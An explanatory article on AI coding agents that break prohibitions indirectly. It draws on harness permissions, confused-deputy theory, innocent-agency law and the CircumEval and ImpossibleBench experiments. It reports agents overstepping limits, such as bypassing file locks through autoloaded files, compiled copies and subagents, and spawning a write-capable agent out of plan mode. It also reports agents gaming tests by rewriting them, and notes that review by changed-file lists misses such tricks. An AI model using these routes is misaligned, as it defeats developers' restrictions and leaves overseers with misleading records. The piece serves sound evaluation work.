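# Measuring whether AI agents carry out forbidden actions through tools, scripts or other agents

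## How agents act through tools, scripts and other agents

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing actions, seeing their results and choosing again. Agents write software, sort email and query databases, and users often limit what an agent may do. An agent can sometimes still commit an indirect violation, which means reaching a forbidden result by writing a script, using a tool that nobody restricted or instructing another agent.

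In a case reported in March 2026, Google's Gemini was working in the plan-only mode of a coding program, a setting for proposing changes without making any. According to *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study of users' posts on X for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Gemini "reportedly" started a separate agent with permission to write files, so that this second agent could make the changes. The evidence is a single post, and the study does not give the version of Gemini.

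### The agent loop, the harness and its limits

For example, a developer runs an online shop, and one of its tests (short programs that check the rest of the code) has started failing because the checkout total is a cent too high. She asks a coding agent to find and fix the fault, but tells it to leave the file tax.py alone because her accountant has just approved the tax calculation in it.

The model can only produce text. A harness is the software that gives the model its tools, runs the actions it picks and applies the rules. To look at a file, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and gives its details, and the harness carries it out. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model reads its context (all the text in front of it) and proposes an action, the action runs, and the result joins the context for the next step. In the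 shop, the agent might read the failing test, run it, open the checkout code, change a line and run the test again. The model works out this sequence as it goes, partly from files and web pages that the developer has never checked. The full record of one run, with every message, action and result, is called its trajectory.

So far the developer's restriction is one sentence in that context, but she can also make it a permission rule. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule can allow a kind of tool call, deny it, or make the harness ask a person first. The harness checks deny rules before the others, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries to do but not what Claude Code allows. If a rule denies edits to tax.py, the model can still request one, but the harness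 will block it.

A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces around a running program, limiting which files and network addresses it can reach. Instructors at UT Austin teach that a sandbox determines what the agent can touch, while approval rules determine when it must ask. OpenAI's Codex has a separate setting for each. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic. When turned on, it covers the shell commands (text commands to the operating system) that the model runs and every process those commands start. The built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox, under the permission rules. The agent can therefore reach the same file through a shell command or a built-in tool, and the University of Vermont warns in its guidance on Claude Code that a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

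### Three routes around a blocked action

Suppose the developer has written her rule against edits to tax.py and left the sandbox off.

The agent still has a command line, which can start almost any program on the machine and so can do most of what the narrower tools do. In Claude Code, a rule against editing a file also blocks a set of common shell commands and any command that sends its output straight into the file, but it does not block a script that opens the file itself. Rules against particular commands have a similar gap, because they match the text of the command, and a differently written command can start the same program. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Shaffer Shane and colleagues list a live example in which an AI system recognised that it could not delete files, then found another way to delete them that nothing blocked. A sandbox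 closes much of this gap. Anthropic says the limits of Claude Code's sandbox apply to all scripts and subprocesses, so if the settings forbid writing to tax.py, the operating system refuses the write whichever program attempts it.

When an agent changes a file by running a program, the log records the command and whatever the program printed, but not what the program did to the disk. If the agent wrote the script a few steps earlier, a reviewer can read it in that tool call and work out its effect. If the script was already part of the project, the log may contain only its name. The agent may also change tax.py unintentionally, for example by running a formatting tool that rewrites every file in the folder. Comparing tax.py before and after the run shows whether it changed, which a reviewer often can't tell from the log alone.

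Persistent code is code that an agent leaves behind to run later or automatically, such as a scheduled job or a start-up file. The agent in the shop could leave tax.py alone during the run but add a step to the release script that alters the file the next time the developer publishes the site. In one post from the same study, a Gemini agent edited a workflow file, which lists jobs that the code-hosting service GitHub runs automatically, and changed its own permission in that file from reading the project's files to writing them.

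Stored instructions can have the same delayed effect, even though they are not strictly code. Claude Code keeps the definitions of subagents (agents that another agent starts) as text files. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the harness picks up edits to a definition within seconds and uses them for the next delegation. A subagent can also have a memory folder that persists between conversations. The harness loads the opening of the folder's main file, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, into the subagent's instructions, so what an agent writes there can affect later runs.

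A reviewer of the log sees only an edit to a permitted file, because the breach happens after the trajectory has ended, perhaps on another machine and under another account. Only the scheduler or the hosting service would have a record of it. To catch the breach in advance, someone has to work out from the edit what the new line will do when it runs.

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and instructs subagents, each of which it starts with an ordinary tool call. If a subagent has a tool that the orchestrator lacks, the subagent can make the edit instead, as reportedly happened with Gemini. The developer's rule would be more effective against a subagent than against a script, because in Claude Code a deny rule in the settings applies to subagents as well as to the main conversation. A limit doesn't carry over to subagents if it exists only as a sentence in the conversation, or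 only as a shorter list of tools for the orchestrator.

The orchestrator's log contains the message it sent to the subagent and the final report it received, while everything the subagent did in between is in a separate record. In Claude Code, each message from inside a subagent includes the identifier of the tool call that started the subagent, according to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*. A reviewer who collects both records can therefore rebuild the whole trajectory. Hermes, a harness from Nous Research, keeps notices about a subagent's background processes out of the parent conversation by default and writes them to a debug log instead. If Hermes stops while a subagent is still working, it records the outcome as unknown because it cannot prove whether the subagent's external effects happened, according to Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*.

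### How a prohibition drops out between agents

Subagents are now a standard feature, and Claude Code, Codex and the code editor Cursor all support them. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common pattern, in which a main agent splits up the task and each subagent works on its part in an isolated context, with a specialised prompt and a short list of tools, before returning its results. The contexts are isolated so that subagents can work in parallel and the search results and file contents they read do not crowd the main agent's context.

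The drawback is that a subagent starts with very little information. In Claude Code, it normally gets its own standing instructions, the orchestrator's message, descriptions of its tools and the project's instruction file. It does not get the earlier conversation, the results of the orchestrator's tool calls or the orchestrator's standing instructions. Nous Research's manual covers the same point under the heading "Subagents Know Nothing". However, a fork, which is a special kind of subagent, copies the whole conversation, and from version 2.1.302 of Claude Code the model can start one without any set-up by the developer. Two of Claude Code's built-in research subagents skip even the project's instruction file, to save time and money, and a developer can set a custom subagent to do the same.

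A subagent's tools and permissions can also differ from the orchestrator's. A Claude Code subagent inherits most of the orchestrator's tools unless its definition lists particular ones. The definition can narrow that set, and it can also connect the subagent to outside services that the main conversation cannot reach. Permission modes determine when the harness stops to ask, and a subagent's mode can depend on the main conversation's. If the main conversation is in plan mode, an ordinary subagent stays in plan mode whatever its definition specifies, so the move that the X user attributed to Gemini should fail there. But if the main conversation is in the default mode, which asks before edits, Anthropic lets a subagent run in a mode that accepts file edits without asking.

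In the shop example, the orchestrator is twenty steps into the job and has traced the extra cent to a rounding error. It delegates the repair to a subagent with a sensible brief containing the name of the failing test, the error message, the likely cause and a request to make the test pass. The brief omits the warning about tax.py because the orchestrator was summarising a technical problem, and the accountant's approval wasn't part of that problem. The subagent finds that the rounding happens in tax.py, corrects it there, runs the test and reports success, which the orchestrator relays. The subagent has done the one thing the developer asked the agent not to do, although neither agent set out to disobey her.

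She may not find out, either. Only the subagent's final message returns to the orchestrator, and Anthropic notes that the orchestrator may summarise that message again in its own reply. Either message could omit the name of the changed file. Hermes reduces this risk by instructing every subagent to list the files it modified in its summary.

These harnesses rely on the orchestrator to pass on what matters. Anthropic advises putting any file paths, error messages or decisions that the subagent needs directly into the brief. One of Nous Research's sample briefs, for a project-wide clean-up, forbids changes to the test files. The orchestrator has to include any such prohibition each time it delegates. Developers can restrict subagents more reliably with a line in the project's instruction file, which reaches most subagents without the orchestrator's help but is still only advice. They can also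 set a deny rule, which applies even if no one mentions it, though it still has the gap for scripts.

Anyone judging a real incident should therefore look for the orchestrator's brief. An accident is the more likely explanation if the brief omits the prohibition, but it is hard to believe if the orchestrator requested the same edit that the harness had just refused. The published account of the Gemini case mentions the second agent's write permission but doesn't include the brief, so it is hard to tell whether Gemini was evading plan-only mode or delegating work as usual.

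### Prompt injection, misuse and reward hacking

Some other failures can leave a similar log but have different causes. In prompt injection, an outsider plants text where the agent will read it, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. A comment in a code library that the shop downloads might direct any coding agent to edit tax.py. Muruaga counts retrieved documents, tool outputs and subagents' messages among the things an attacker can influence. Delegation therefore gives planted text another way to reach the agent, because a subagent can read the comment and repeat it in its report. From version 2.1.210, Claude Code scans each subagent's final message for text that imitates the harness's own control tags and neutralizes it. An agent under injection may well use a script or a subagent to carry out the attacker's instructions, but an indirect violation can also happen without an attacker.

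In misuse, the harm originates with the person instructing the agent. If the developer asked the agent to under-report the shop's sales tax, an agent that complied would do harm without breaking any of her instructions. Researchers at Anthropic call this harmful compliance and distinguish it from agentic misalignment, in which a model pursues "its own motivation against a user's instructions". Some indirect violations are cases of agentic misalignment, but others are not. The edit to tax.py, for example, went against the developer's instructions but did not stem from any motivation of the model's own.

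Reward hacking means satisfying the scorer without doing the task. In the shop example, the scorer is the failing test, and an agent could make it pass without touching tax.py by writing the expected total straight into the checkout code. The subagent in the story properly fixed the code, but in a file that was off limits. The two behaviours may still be related. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, speaking to Scientific American about agents that exploit ambiguities in their rules, traced the behaviour to an older problem in machine learning. The two can also happen at once. If the developer had protected the test file instead of tax.py, an agent that used a script to rewrite the test would have cheated the scorer and broken the prohibition with the same edit.

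## When indirect action breaks a rule

In the shop example, the developer told the orchestrator to leave tax.py alone, and a subagent that never saw her instruction edited the file. Whether that edit broke her rule depends on exactly what she prohibited, and how much either agent is to blame depends on what it knew and caused. Computer-security researchers worked through many of these questions long before language models, and their best-known case is a program that overwrote its owner's billing records.

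### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. To save these, it had a licence from Tymshare to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler's licence covered it, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records.

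According to Hardy, the compiler went wrong because it "serves two masters". It had some access from the customer and some from its licence, and it could not specify which to use for a particular write. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), point out that the compiler used only legitimate access, but "for the wrong purpose". They call a program that manages access from several sources a deputy, and a confused deputy is one that somebody has manipulated into misusing that access.

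The obvious fixes don't work well. The compiler could refuse to write into other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to a list of sensitive files, including the billing file, but someone would have to update the list whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare did let the compiler choose which of its two sources of access to use, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy also notes that the code for debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when Tymshare added the licence. Similarly, a subagent that has worked safely for months can become unsafe if a developer gives it one more tool.

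Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not give one to the compiler. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave the first formal definition of a program that is free of confused deputy attacks.

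A subagent usually handles an orchestrator's brief the way Tymshare's compiler handled a user's request. The brief contains a filename, and the subagent opens that file with its own permissions. Some newer systems instead limit authority along the whole chain of agents. Unlike a compiler, a subagent can read a request and refuse it, but only if it has information that gives it a reason to.

### Permission and authority

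Hardy's customer had no permission to write the billing file and still got it overwritten. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), describe this gap by separating permission, which is what a program may do directly, from authority, which also includes what it can cause through other programs. They adapted the distinction from work that Bishop and Snyder published in 1979. (*Capability Myths Demolished* uses "authority" more loosely, for any ability to access a resource.)

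Suppose agent A has permission to read a file and send messages to agent B, and B has permission to write to the file. A has no permission to write to it, so A's authority over the file depends on how B behaves. If B writes whatever text A sends, A controls the contents as fully as if it had write permission. If B refuses every request, A has no authority to change the file. If B corrects spelling mistakes that A points out and refuses everything else, A's authority is limited to getting spelling mistakes corrected. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) uses the same arrangement, in which a user called Bob asks Alice to write to a system file.

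An administrator who checks only A's permissions will find nothing wrong. Miller classifies all such checks as unsafe. Even a perfect forecast of every permission A will ever gain would miss the problem, because B can do the writing without passing its permission to A.

A safe check has to cover authority, but nobody can generally calculate in advance what A will be able to bring about, because that depends on the behaviour of other programs. Miller therefore works with two larger sets that are certain to contain the answer. Call A's eventual authority EA. The topology-only bound, TA, contains every effect that could travel along the existing permissions if all the programs cooperated. The behaviour-based bound, BA, leaves out effects that known facts about some of the programs rule out. This gives:

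EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

If "A changes the file" is absent from either of the larger sets, it is also absent from EA, so the file is safe from A. In the example, TA does contain it, because A can reach B and B can reach the file. A direct message would connect A to B, and so would a notes file that A may write and B reads.

TA is easy to calculate but too strict for most uses, since any orchestrator that can message a subagent with write access would fail. BA is more useful, but someone has to establish how B behaves, which for a short program can be done by reading its code. If B is a language model, nobody can show from its instructions that it will refuse every request A might make, so its expected good behaviour is a poor basis for the calculation. A much better basis would be a small fixed program between B and the file that accepts a change only with the owner's approval. Miller's definitions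 are informal, and *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal versions of them and of the bounds.

Miller also points out that the principle of least privilege, the standard advice to give a program only the access it needs, could mean either the least permission or the least authority. An orchestrator with no edit tool looks well restricted by its permissions, but its authority includes anything its subagents will do when asked. Developers use orchestrators to get work done through other agents, so this wider authority is not a fault in itself. An agent can also have this kind of authority over a file and still be forbidden to change it.

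### Three readings of a prohibition

An instruction such as "don't edit tax.py" can be a rule about an act ("do not use the edit tool on tax.py"), an outcome ("tax.py must not change") or a purpose ("changes to the tax calculation need the accountant's approval"). An agent in the shop could break one of these rules without breaking another. In the table, the accountant has approved a change only in the last row.

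| What the agent does | Act rule | Outcome rule | Purpose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the calculation in tax.py with the edit tool | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Changes it with a script | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| Has a subagent change it with the edit tool | Unclear | Breach | Breach |
| Leaves a job that changes it at the next release | No breach | Breach when the job runs | Breach when the job runs |
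| Runs a formatter that alters only the spacing in tax.py | No breach | Breach | No breach |
| Copies the calculation to a new file, changes the copy and makes the checkout use it | No breach | No breach | Breach |
| Uses the edit tool on tax.py after the accountant approves the change | Breach | Breach | No breach |

The act rule covers the fewest indirect routes, and "do not use the edit tool" leaves unclear whether the agent may get a subagent to use it. The outcome rule covers every route to the file, including persistent code, but it also prohibits the harmless formatter and misses the copied calculation. The purpose rule comes closest to what the developer wanted, but it is the hardest to check automatically because someone has to judge what counts as a change to the calculation. Neither a deny rule nor a before-and-after comparison of the file can establish whether the accountant would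 have objected.

Outcome rules are also harder to specify when the outcome depends on someone else. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi, 2024) describes a new factory on a river where more than 100 grams of a pollutant a day would kill the fish. An older factory upstream can already dump up to 60 grams a day. If the new factory may dump only an amount that ensures the fish survive, its limit is 40 grams. If it may dump any amount that leaves their survival possible, its limit is 100 grams, because the older factory might dump nothing.

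An orchestrator that delegates a repair is in much the same position as the new factory. If it must ensure that tax.py stays unchanged, it has to at least tell the subagent about the prohibition. Strictly speaking, it also needs a technical block in case the subagent ignores the message. If it only has to make it possible for tax.py to stay unchanged, it can omit the prohibition, provided the subagent could have fixed the fault elsewhere. A developer who writes "tax.py must not change" almost certainly wants the stricter version. Designers of multi-agent tests should state which version they are scoring.

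### Violation, accident or delegation

Even when it is clear what a rule forbids, a deliberate workaround, an accident and ordinary delegation can leave similar logs. To tell them apart, a reviewer can start by asking whether the forbidden result occurred or the agent only attempted it. If an agent runs a script to rewrite tax.py and a sandbox stops the write, the file is unchanged, so the agent has not broken a rule against changing it. The attempt is still evidence of how the agent would behave without the sandbox, so it is worth counting, but separately from completed changes.

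The reviewer then has to ask whether the agent's contribution caused the result, which can be checked by asking whether the file would have changed anyway. If the developer's nightly job rewrote tax.py during the run, comparing the file before and after would show a change that had nothing to do with the agent. An orchestrator that asks a subagent to edit the file clearly causes the edit. One that asks only for a passing test contributes less directly, because the subagent chose where to make the repair.

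The best evidence that an agent knew of a rule is the text in its context before it acted, such as the developer's instruction or an error message from the harness refusing the same edit. The refusal is stronger evidence because it arrives when the agent tries the forbidden action, whereas an instruction from thousands of lines earlier may have had little influence by then. The relevant knowledge can also be split between agents, as it was in the shop, where neither agent knew both the prohibition and the location of the repair.

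The last question is whether anyone authorised the route, which technical permission alone doesn't show. Tymshare gave its compiler a licence so that it could save statistics, but nobody had agreed to let customers overwrite the billing file. Similarly, a developer who gives a subagent general write access has not necessarily approved a change to tax.py. The approval also has to come from someone entitled to give it, because an orchestrator that could approve exceptions to its own restrictions could escape any of them by delegating.

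The subagent's edit in the shop is an indirect violation of the outcome rule because the agents caused the file to change without anyone's approval. The violation is accidental because neither agent knew enough to see the conflict. It would have been a knowing violation if the orchestrator had delegated the edit after the harness blocked it. The same edit would have been legitimate delegation if the accountant had approved the change and the developer had then lifted the restriction and told the orchestrator to delegate it.

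### Acting through an innocent agent

Criminal law has long dealt with people who get others to do what they may not do themselves. *11.3 Innocent agency*, an Attorney-General's Department guide to Australia's federal Criminal Code, illustrates the doctrine with Michael, an English case from 1840. A mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a vial of poison, told her it was medicine and asked her to give it to the baby. The nurse did not, but the nurse's five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose. The law treated the boy's act as the mother's own, so she was guilty of murder even though her plan had not gone as she intended.

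Under the Australian provision, the test is whether the conduct would have been an offence if the defendant had engaged in it personally. For agents, the equivalent test is whether the orchestrator would have broken its rule by making the edit itself. If so, it doesn't matter that the subagent was free to edit the file. The provision also lets a court combine the conduct of two people. Someone who posts a fraudulent order and sends an unwitting helper to collect the goods has obtained them by deception, although neither person carried out every step. By the same reasoning, an orchestrator would be responsible for a forbidden change that it had split into harmless-looking steps for several subagents.

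The section of the U.S. Code titled *Principals* (2011) makes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" punishable as a principal, or main offender, if performing the act directly would be an offence. According to the official note, this applies even if the person "intentionally refrained from the direct act". An orchestrator that avoids the edit tool because of a rule, and then has a subagent make the same edit, closely fits that description.

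The person who does the act may have committed no crime. Williams (1992), in *Innocent Agency and Causation*, stresses that the doctrine of innocent agency does not make the instigator an accessory to the innocent agent's "noncrime". He also argues that causation deserves more attention. A reviewer can likewise hold an orchestrator responsible for what it caused even if the subagent broke no rule of its own. Despite the doctrine's name, the Australian provision doesn't require proof that the agent was innocent. If a subagent knew of the prohibition and went ahead, the reviewer can count the violation against both agents.

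The legal comparison is weaker for accidents and intention. Under the Australian code, the defendant must have intentionally brought about the other person's conduct, so an orchestrator that merely left a warning out of its brief would fall outside the doctrine. Courts have long experience inferring what people intend, but researchers have no agreed way to establish that a language model intended anything, so it is safer to record what information the model had and what it then did.

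### Agents that follow the literal words

A reasonable objection is that an agent that obeys a rule's literal words hasn't broken it, and that whoever wrote the rule badly is at fault. Hardy himself says that nobody can blame the code that wrote the debugging output where the customer asked, and he wanted to fix the system's design. The developer could have written a broader rule in a few seconds. An agent that searched every instruction for unstated purposes would be unpredictable and would probably refuse a lot of harmless work. The law also leaves some gaps in its wording open. According to the Attorney-General's Department, a private citizen who forces an official to abuse public office is not liable for that offence through innocent agency, because only an official can commit it.

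The objection succeeds for a genuine act rule. The developer might have banned the edit tool because it kept corrupting her files, and be happy for the agent to use a script. A test that scored the script as a violation would then be wrong. Under an outcome rule, the objection fails for most workarounds. The rule "tax.py must not change" mentions no tool, so it already covers changes made through scripts, subagents and scheduled jobs. Only something like the copied calculation falls outside its literal wording.

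Under a purpose rule, whether an indirect action is a violation depends on what the agent knew. The developer in the shop explained that the accountant had just approved the calculation, so an agent that moved it to a new file and changed it there could hardly claim to have respected her request. The agent would have a much stronger defence if she had given no reason, although it could still have asked her if it was in doubt.

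Many real instructions don't make clear whether they forbid only a particular action or any action with the same outcome, and some models have read "don't edit read-only files" narrowly in experiments. A researcher who wants to count violations should therefore state the rule as an outcome, or give its purpose, and separately report cases where the agent's reading was reasonable. If an agent's messages show that it understood what the developer wanted and looked for a route the wording had missed, the poor wording doesn't excuse it, and the developer has good reason both to rewrite the rule and to supervise the agent more closely.

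## Experiments with locked files

Researchers can provoke an indirect violation by locking a file and then asking an agent for a change that requires editing it. Agrawal, Gil and Scheurer (2026) built such a test, CircumEval, in *Door's Locked, Try the Window*. It consists of eight small repair jobs in FastAPI, a Python framework for web services. An agent that respects the lock can't do everything the user asked, so it should stop and say which file is locked and what needs changing.

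The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.4 in Codex, with each harness's standing instructions unchanged. Given an ordinary request to repair a fault in a locked file, every model bypassed the lock in at least 89% of runs. The rates varied widely with the wording of the request, and one model behaved quite differently on a second codebase.

### Source-locked and test-locked tasks

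In five of the tasks, which the researchers call source-locked, the faulty program file is read-only. The tests that reveal the fault are correct, but the agent may edit them. The task in the shop would have been source-locked if the developer had made tax.py read-only while it still contained the rounding error.

The other three tasks are test-locked, meaning the agent may edit the faulty program file, but a read-only test passes only if the fault remains. For example, FastAPI has a setting that removes empty fields from a response. In one task this setting has stopped working and the user complains about the empty fields, but the locked test checks that those fields are present. A correct repair makes the test fail, so the agent should repair the program and report that the test is wrong.

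The lock was stronger than an ordinary read-only setting. The protected file belonged to the administrator, an extra flag blocked deletion and permission changes, and the agent ran under an ordinary account in an isolated container. The plain request did not mention the lock, so the agent had no sign of it until the operating system blocked its edit. In nearly every source-locked run, the agent then tried several standard ways to lift the lock, and the system blocked those too.

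Agrawal and colleagues did not count these refused attempts. They scored a run as a circumvention only if the agent then used another route and the relevant test passed. They logged workarounds that failed to make the test pass but left them out of the rates.

### How the wording of the request changed the rates

Each model ran each task 30 times with the plain request, a normal bug report naming the failing test, and 10 times with each of five other prompts. One of these was a pasted error log followed by "can you fix this?", and the other four added an instruction to the plain request. The table pools the published counts. Each cell gives the rate on source-locked tasks, then the rate on test-locked tasks.

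| Prompt | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 100% / 40% | 89% / 66% | 99% / 94% |
| Pasted error log | 98% / 20% | 94% / 20% | 10% / 0% |
| Plain request, plus "Don't edit read only files" | 100% / 3% | 100% / 10% | 46% / 27% |
| Plain request, plus an instruction against access and workarounds | 24% / 0% | 22% / 3% | 94% / 33% |
| The same instruction, plus "Report the issue and stop" | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
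| Plain request, plus an instruction to stop and report a fault in a read-only file | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

On source-locked tasks, the short warning did not change how often Opus 4.6 circumvented the lock, and Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 89% to 100%. The longer instruction against workarounds lowered the rate for both Claude models, but GPT-5.4 circumvented the lock about twice as often with it as with the short warning. Only the two prompts that told the agent to report the problem and stop brought every rate to zero.

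With the error log, GPT-5.4's source-locked rate fell from 99% to 10%, although the log contained nothing about permissions, while the Claude models' rates barely changed. Agrawal and colleagues have no explanation for this. Developers make both kinds of request every day and would have no reason to expect one to be so much safer than the other.

All three models were more restrained on test-locked tasks. The researchers suggest this may be because an agent facing a locked test can still partly succeed by repairing the program and reporting the failing test, whereas an agent facing a locked program file can only find a workaround or report failure.

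### What the agents took "edit" to mean

The transcripts suggest why the short warning had so little effect. Most often, the model took "Don't edit read only files" to forbid the standard commands for unlocking a file, then reasoned that a workaround was allowed because it didn't change the locked file's text. The models treated the warning as a rule against specific acts, although a developer who writes it almost certainly wants the protected code to keep working as it does now.

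The longer instruction was ambiguous. It read "do NOT attempt to get access to it and create workarounds", and some models took this to mean that they should leave the file alone and create a workaround instead. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the grammar allows this reading. On one task GPT-5.4 circumvented the lock in none of 10 runs with the short warning and in all 10 with the longer instruction, so its 94% may reflect the ambiguous wording more than defiance. When the researchers added "Report the issue and stop" to the same sentence, the rate fell to zero. With that addition, the agent knows what to do when it meets a lock and has less need to work out what the prohibition covers.

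### Real repairs by a forbidden route, and reward hacking

The workarounds fell into a few recurring kinds. In one, the agent put a corrected version of the faulty function in a file that Python or the testing program loads automatically, so that the correction replaced the original as the program ran. In another, it changed the compiled copy of the locked file, which Python keeps to save time. Both workarounds left the locked file unchanged but made the computer run different code. The agent could also alter a test so that the faulty output passed.

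Agrawal and colleagues class the automatically loaded code and the compiled copies as correct repairs made in places the lock did not cover. They class altered tests as reward hacking, because the fault remains. On a source-locked task, an agent that rewrites the test has not bypassed the lock, since it had permission to edit that file. The headline rates count both behaviours. Reward hacking accounted for the smaller share, but altering tests was one of Opus 4.6's two most common methods, so its 100% rate includes some runs in which it left the protected code alone.

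The line between a real repair and reward hacking is also less clear than this classification implies. The most common workaround in both categories of task used a file that only the testing program loads, so the function was corrected while the tests ran, but anyone using the finished software would still encounter the bug. A developer who saw the tests pass would probably believe the agent had fixed it.

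The researchers' first scorer missed the compiled copies. It relied on Git, the version-control program that records changes to a project's files, and the project's settings tell Git to ignore the folder of compiled copies. The project therefore looked unchanged even when the agent had replaced the code behind the locked file. The final scorer also searched the agent's tool calls for commands that write compiled code. A developer who reviews an agent's work by reading the list of changed files would miss the compiled copies too.

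### What a clean record can show

The zeros in the table rest on few runs, especially for any one task. Agrawal and colleagues put a 95% Wilson interval around each of their rates, which gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If the agent breaks the rule in a share p̂ of n runs, the interval contains every true rate p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. A simpler textbook formula uses p̂ instead of p under the square root. After a clean record that formula gives an interval of zero width, as if ten good runs had proved that the agent never breaks the rule.

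With no violations, p̂ is 0. Squaring both sides and dividing by p gives p ≤ z²(1 − p)/n, which rearranges to

p ≤ z²/(n + z²)

Since z² is about 3.84, the upper limit after 10 clean runs (runs without a violation) is 3.84/13.84, or about 28%. After 50 clean runs, it is 3.84/53.84, or about 7%. An agent that breaks the rule in a quarter of runs has about a 6% chance of completing 10 runs without a violation. Bringing the upper limit below 1% would take about 380 clean runs.

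When instructed to stop and report, no model circumvented a lock in 10 runs of each of the five source-locked tasks. These results are compatible with a true circumvention rate for each model of up to 28% on any one task, or 7% across all five. They are good evidence that the instruction works much better than the plain request, but an agent that circumvents a lock 7% of the time would do so often in a company that runs it thousands of times a day.

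The interval also assumes that the runs are independent and have the same underlying rate, which is doubtful when they come from only five tasks. GPT-5.4's 46% with the short warning combines 10 circumventions in 10 runs on each of two tasks with none, one and two in 10 on the other three. The Wilson interval for the pooled result is about 33% to 60%, but none of the five tasks had a rate in that range. More runs of the same tasks would narrow the interval but reveal little about how the model would behave on a sixth task.

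### The same test on Datasette

Agrawal and colleagues repeated the plain request on Datasette, a tool for exploring and publishing data, with two source-locked and two test-locked tasks. They ran each model 20 times per task. Both Claude models circumvented the lock in every source-locked run and in 16 to 19 of the 20 runs on each test-locked task. Opus 4.6 circumvented the lock in 88% of test-locked runs, more than double its test-locked rate on FastAPI.

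GPT-5.4 circumvented the lock in 19 of 20 runs on one test-locked task and never on the other three tasks. When source files were locked, it circumvented the lock in 148 of 150 runs on FastAPI but in none of 40 on Datasette. The researchers describe the two sets of results as consistent, which is fair for the Claude models but hard to accept for GPT-5.4. The difference is too large to be chance variation between runs, so something about the tasks or the codebase must have mattered. Reporting a single percentage for GPT-5.4 without listing the tasks would be misleading.

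The replication supports the narrower conclusion that the behaviour is not specific to FastAPI. The researchers did not test the same model in different harnesses, so each result applies to a specific combination of model and harness.

### The earlier result from ImpossibleBench

A year earlier, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) had tried making test files read-only to prevent cheating in *ImpossibleBench*. They took existing coding tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written description of what the program should do. In the one-off version, a test requires a single wrong answer, while in the conflicting version, the tests require two different answers to the same question. The instructions give the description priority and forbid changes to the tests, so an agent can pass only by cheating.

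The harder set has 349 tasks from real software projects in each version. When agents could read and edit the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and OpenAI's o3 on 49%. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks in this set, but on only 2.9% of those in the one-off version of a set of short programming puzzles.

Blocking changes to the tests affected some models more than others because the models cheated in different ways. When the Claude models cheated on conflicting tasks, they edited the tests in more than 79% of the cases that Zhong and colleagues classified. GPT-5 and o3 relied more on other methods, such as writing code that recognises a particular test or gives a different answer the second time it runs. In the read-only condition, the researchers undid any changes to the tests before scoring. This worked particularly well against Opus 4.1,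 but models could still use the other methods. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. The researchers recommend making tests read-only or hiding them where practical.

The locked tests in CircumEval apply much the same restriction, and its agents also looked for ways around it. The main difference is that in ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues wrote "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS" and told the agent to stop if it found a flawed test, whereas CircumEval makes a plain request and leaves the agent to discover the lock. Most of the Claude models' cheating in ImpossibleBench therefore directly broke a written prohibition.

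Instructions to stop worked very well in CircumEval, but in ImpossibleBench Opus 4.1 cheated in half of its runs despite such an instruction. This may be partly because agents received feedback after each failed submission and had to keep working. For OpenAI's models at least, having a way to end the run mattered more than being told to stop. When Zhong and colleagues let the agent end the run by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1 improved much less.

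Stricter prompts reduced cheating more on the short puzzles than on the larger software tasks. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting puzzles with a loose prompt and on 1% with the strictest, while o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. On the larger software tasks, the strict prompt reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

### Whether a permission error is a prohibition

Many programmers would say that the agents in CircumEval did nothing wrong after the plain request. File permissions are often wrong by accident, and developers routinely correct them in their own projects without asking anyone. The user had asked for a repair, and nobody had told the agent to leave the file alone. The workarounds also left the file's contents unchanged, so they complied with the literal rule that this file must not change.

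Agrawal and colleagues reply that a read-only file signals that people should not edit it, and that a human developer would probably stop and ask. One error message is weak evidence that someone wanted the file left alone, but the typical agent in a source-locked run had been blocked several times, including by a request for an administrator's password, before it chose the workaround that counted against it. By then, it was much less likely that the file had been locked by accident.

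The Claude models' 100% result does not show that they would ignore a prohibition they had understood. The short warning was meant to remove the ambiguity, but its wording still allowed the narrow reading.

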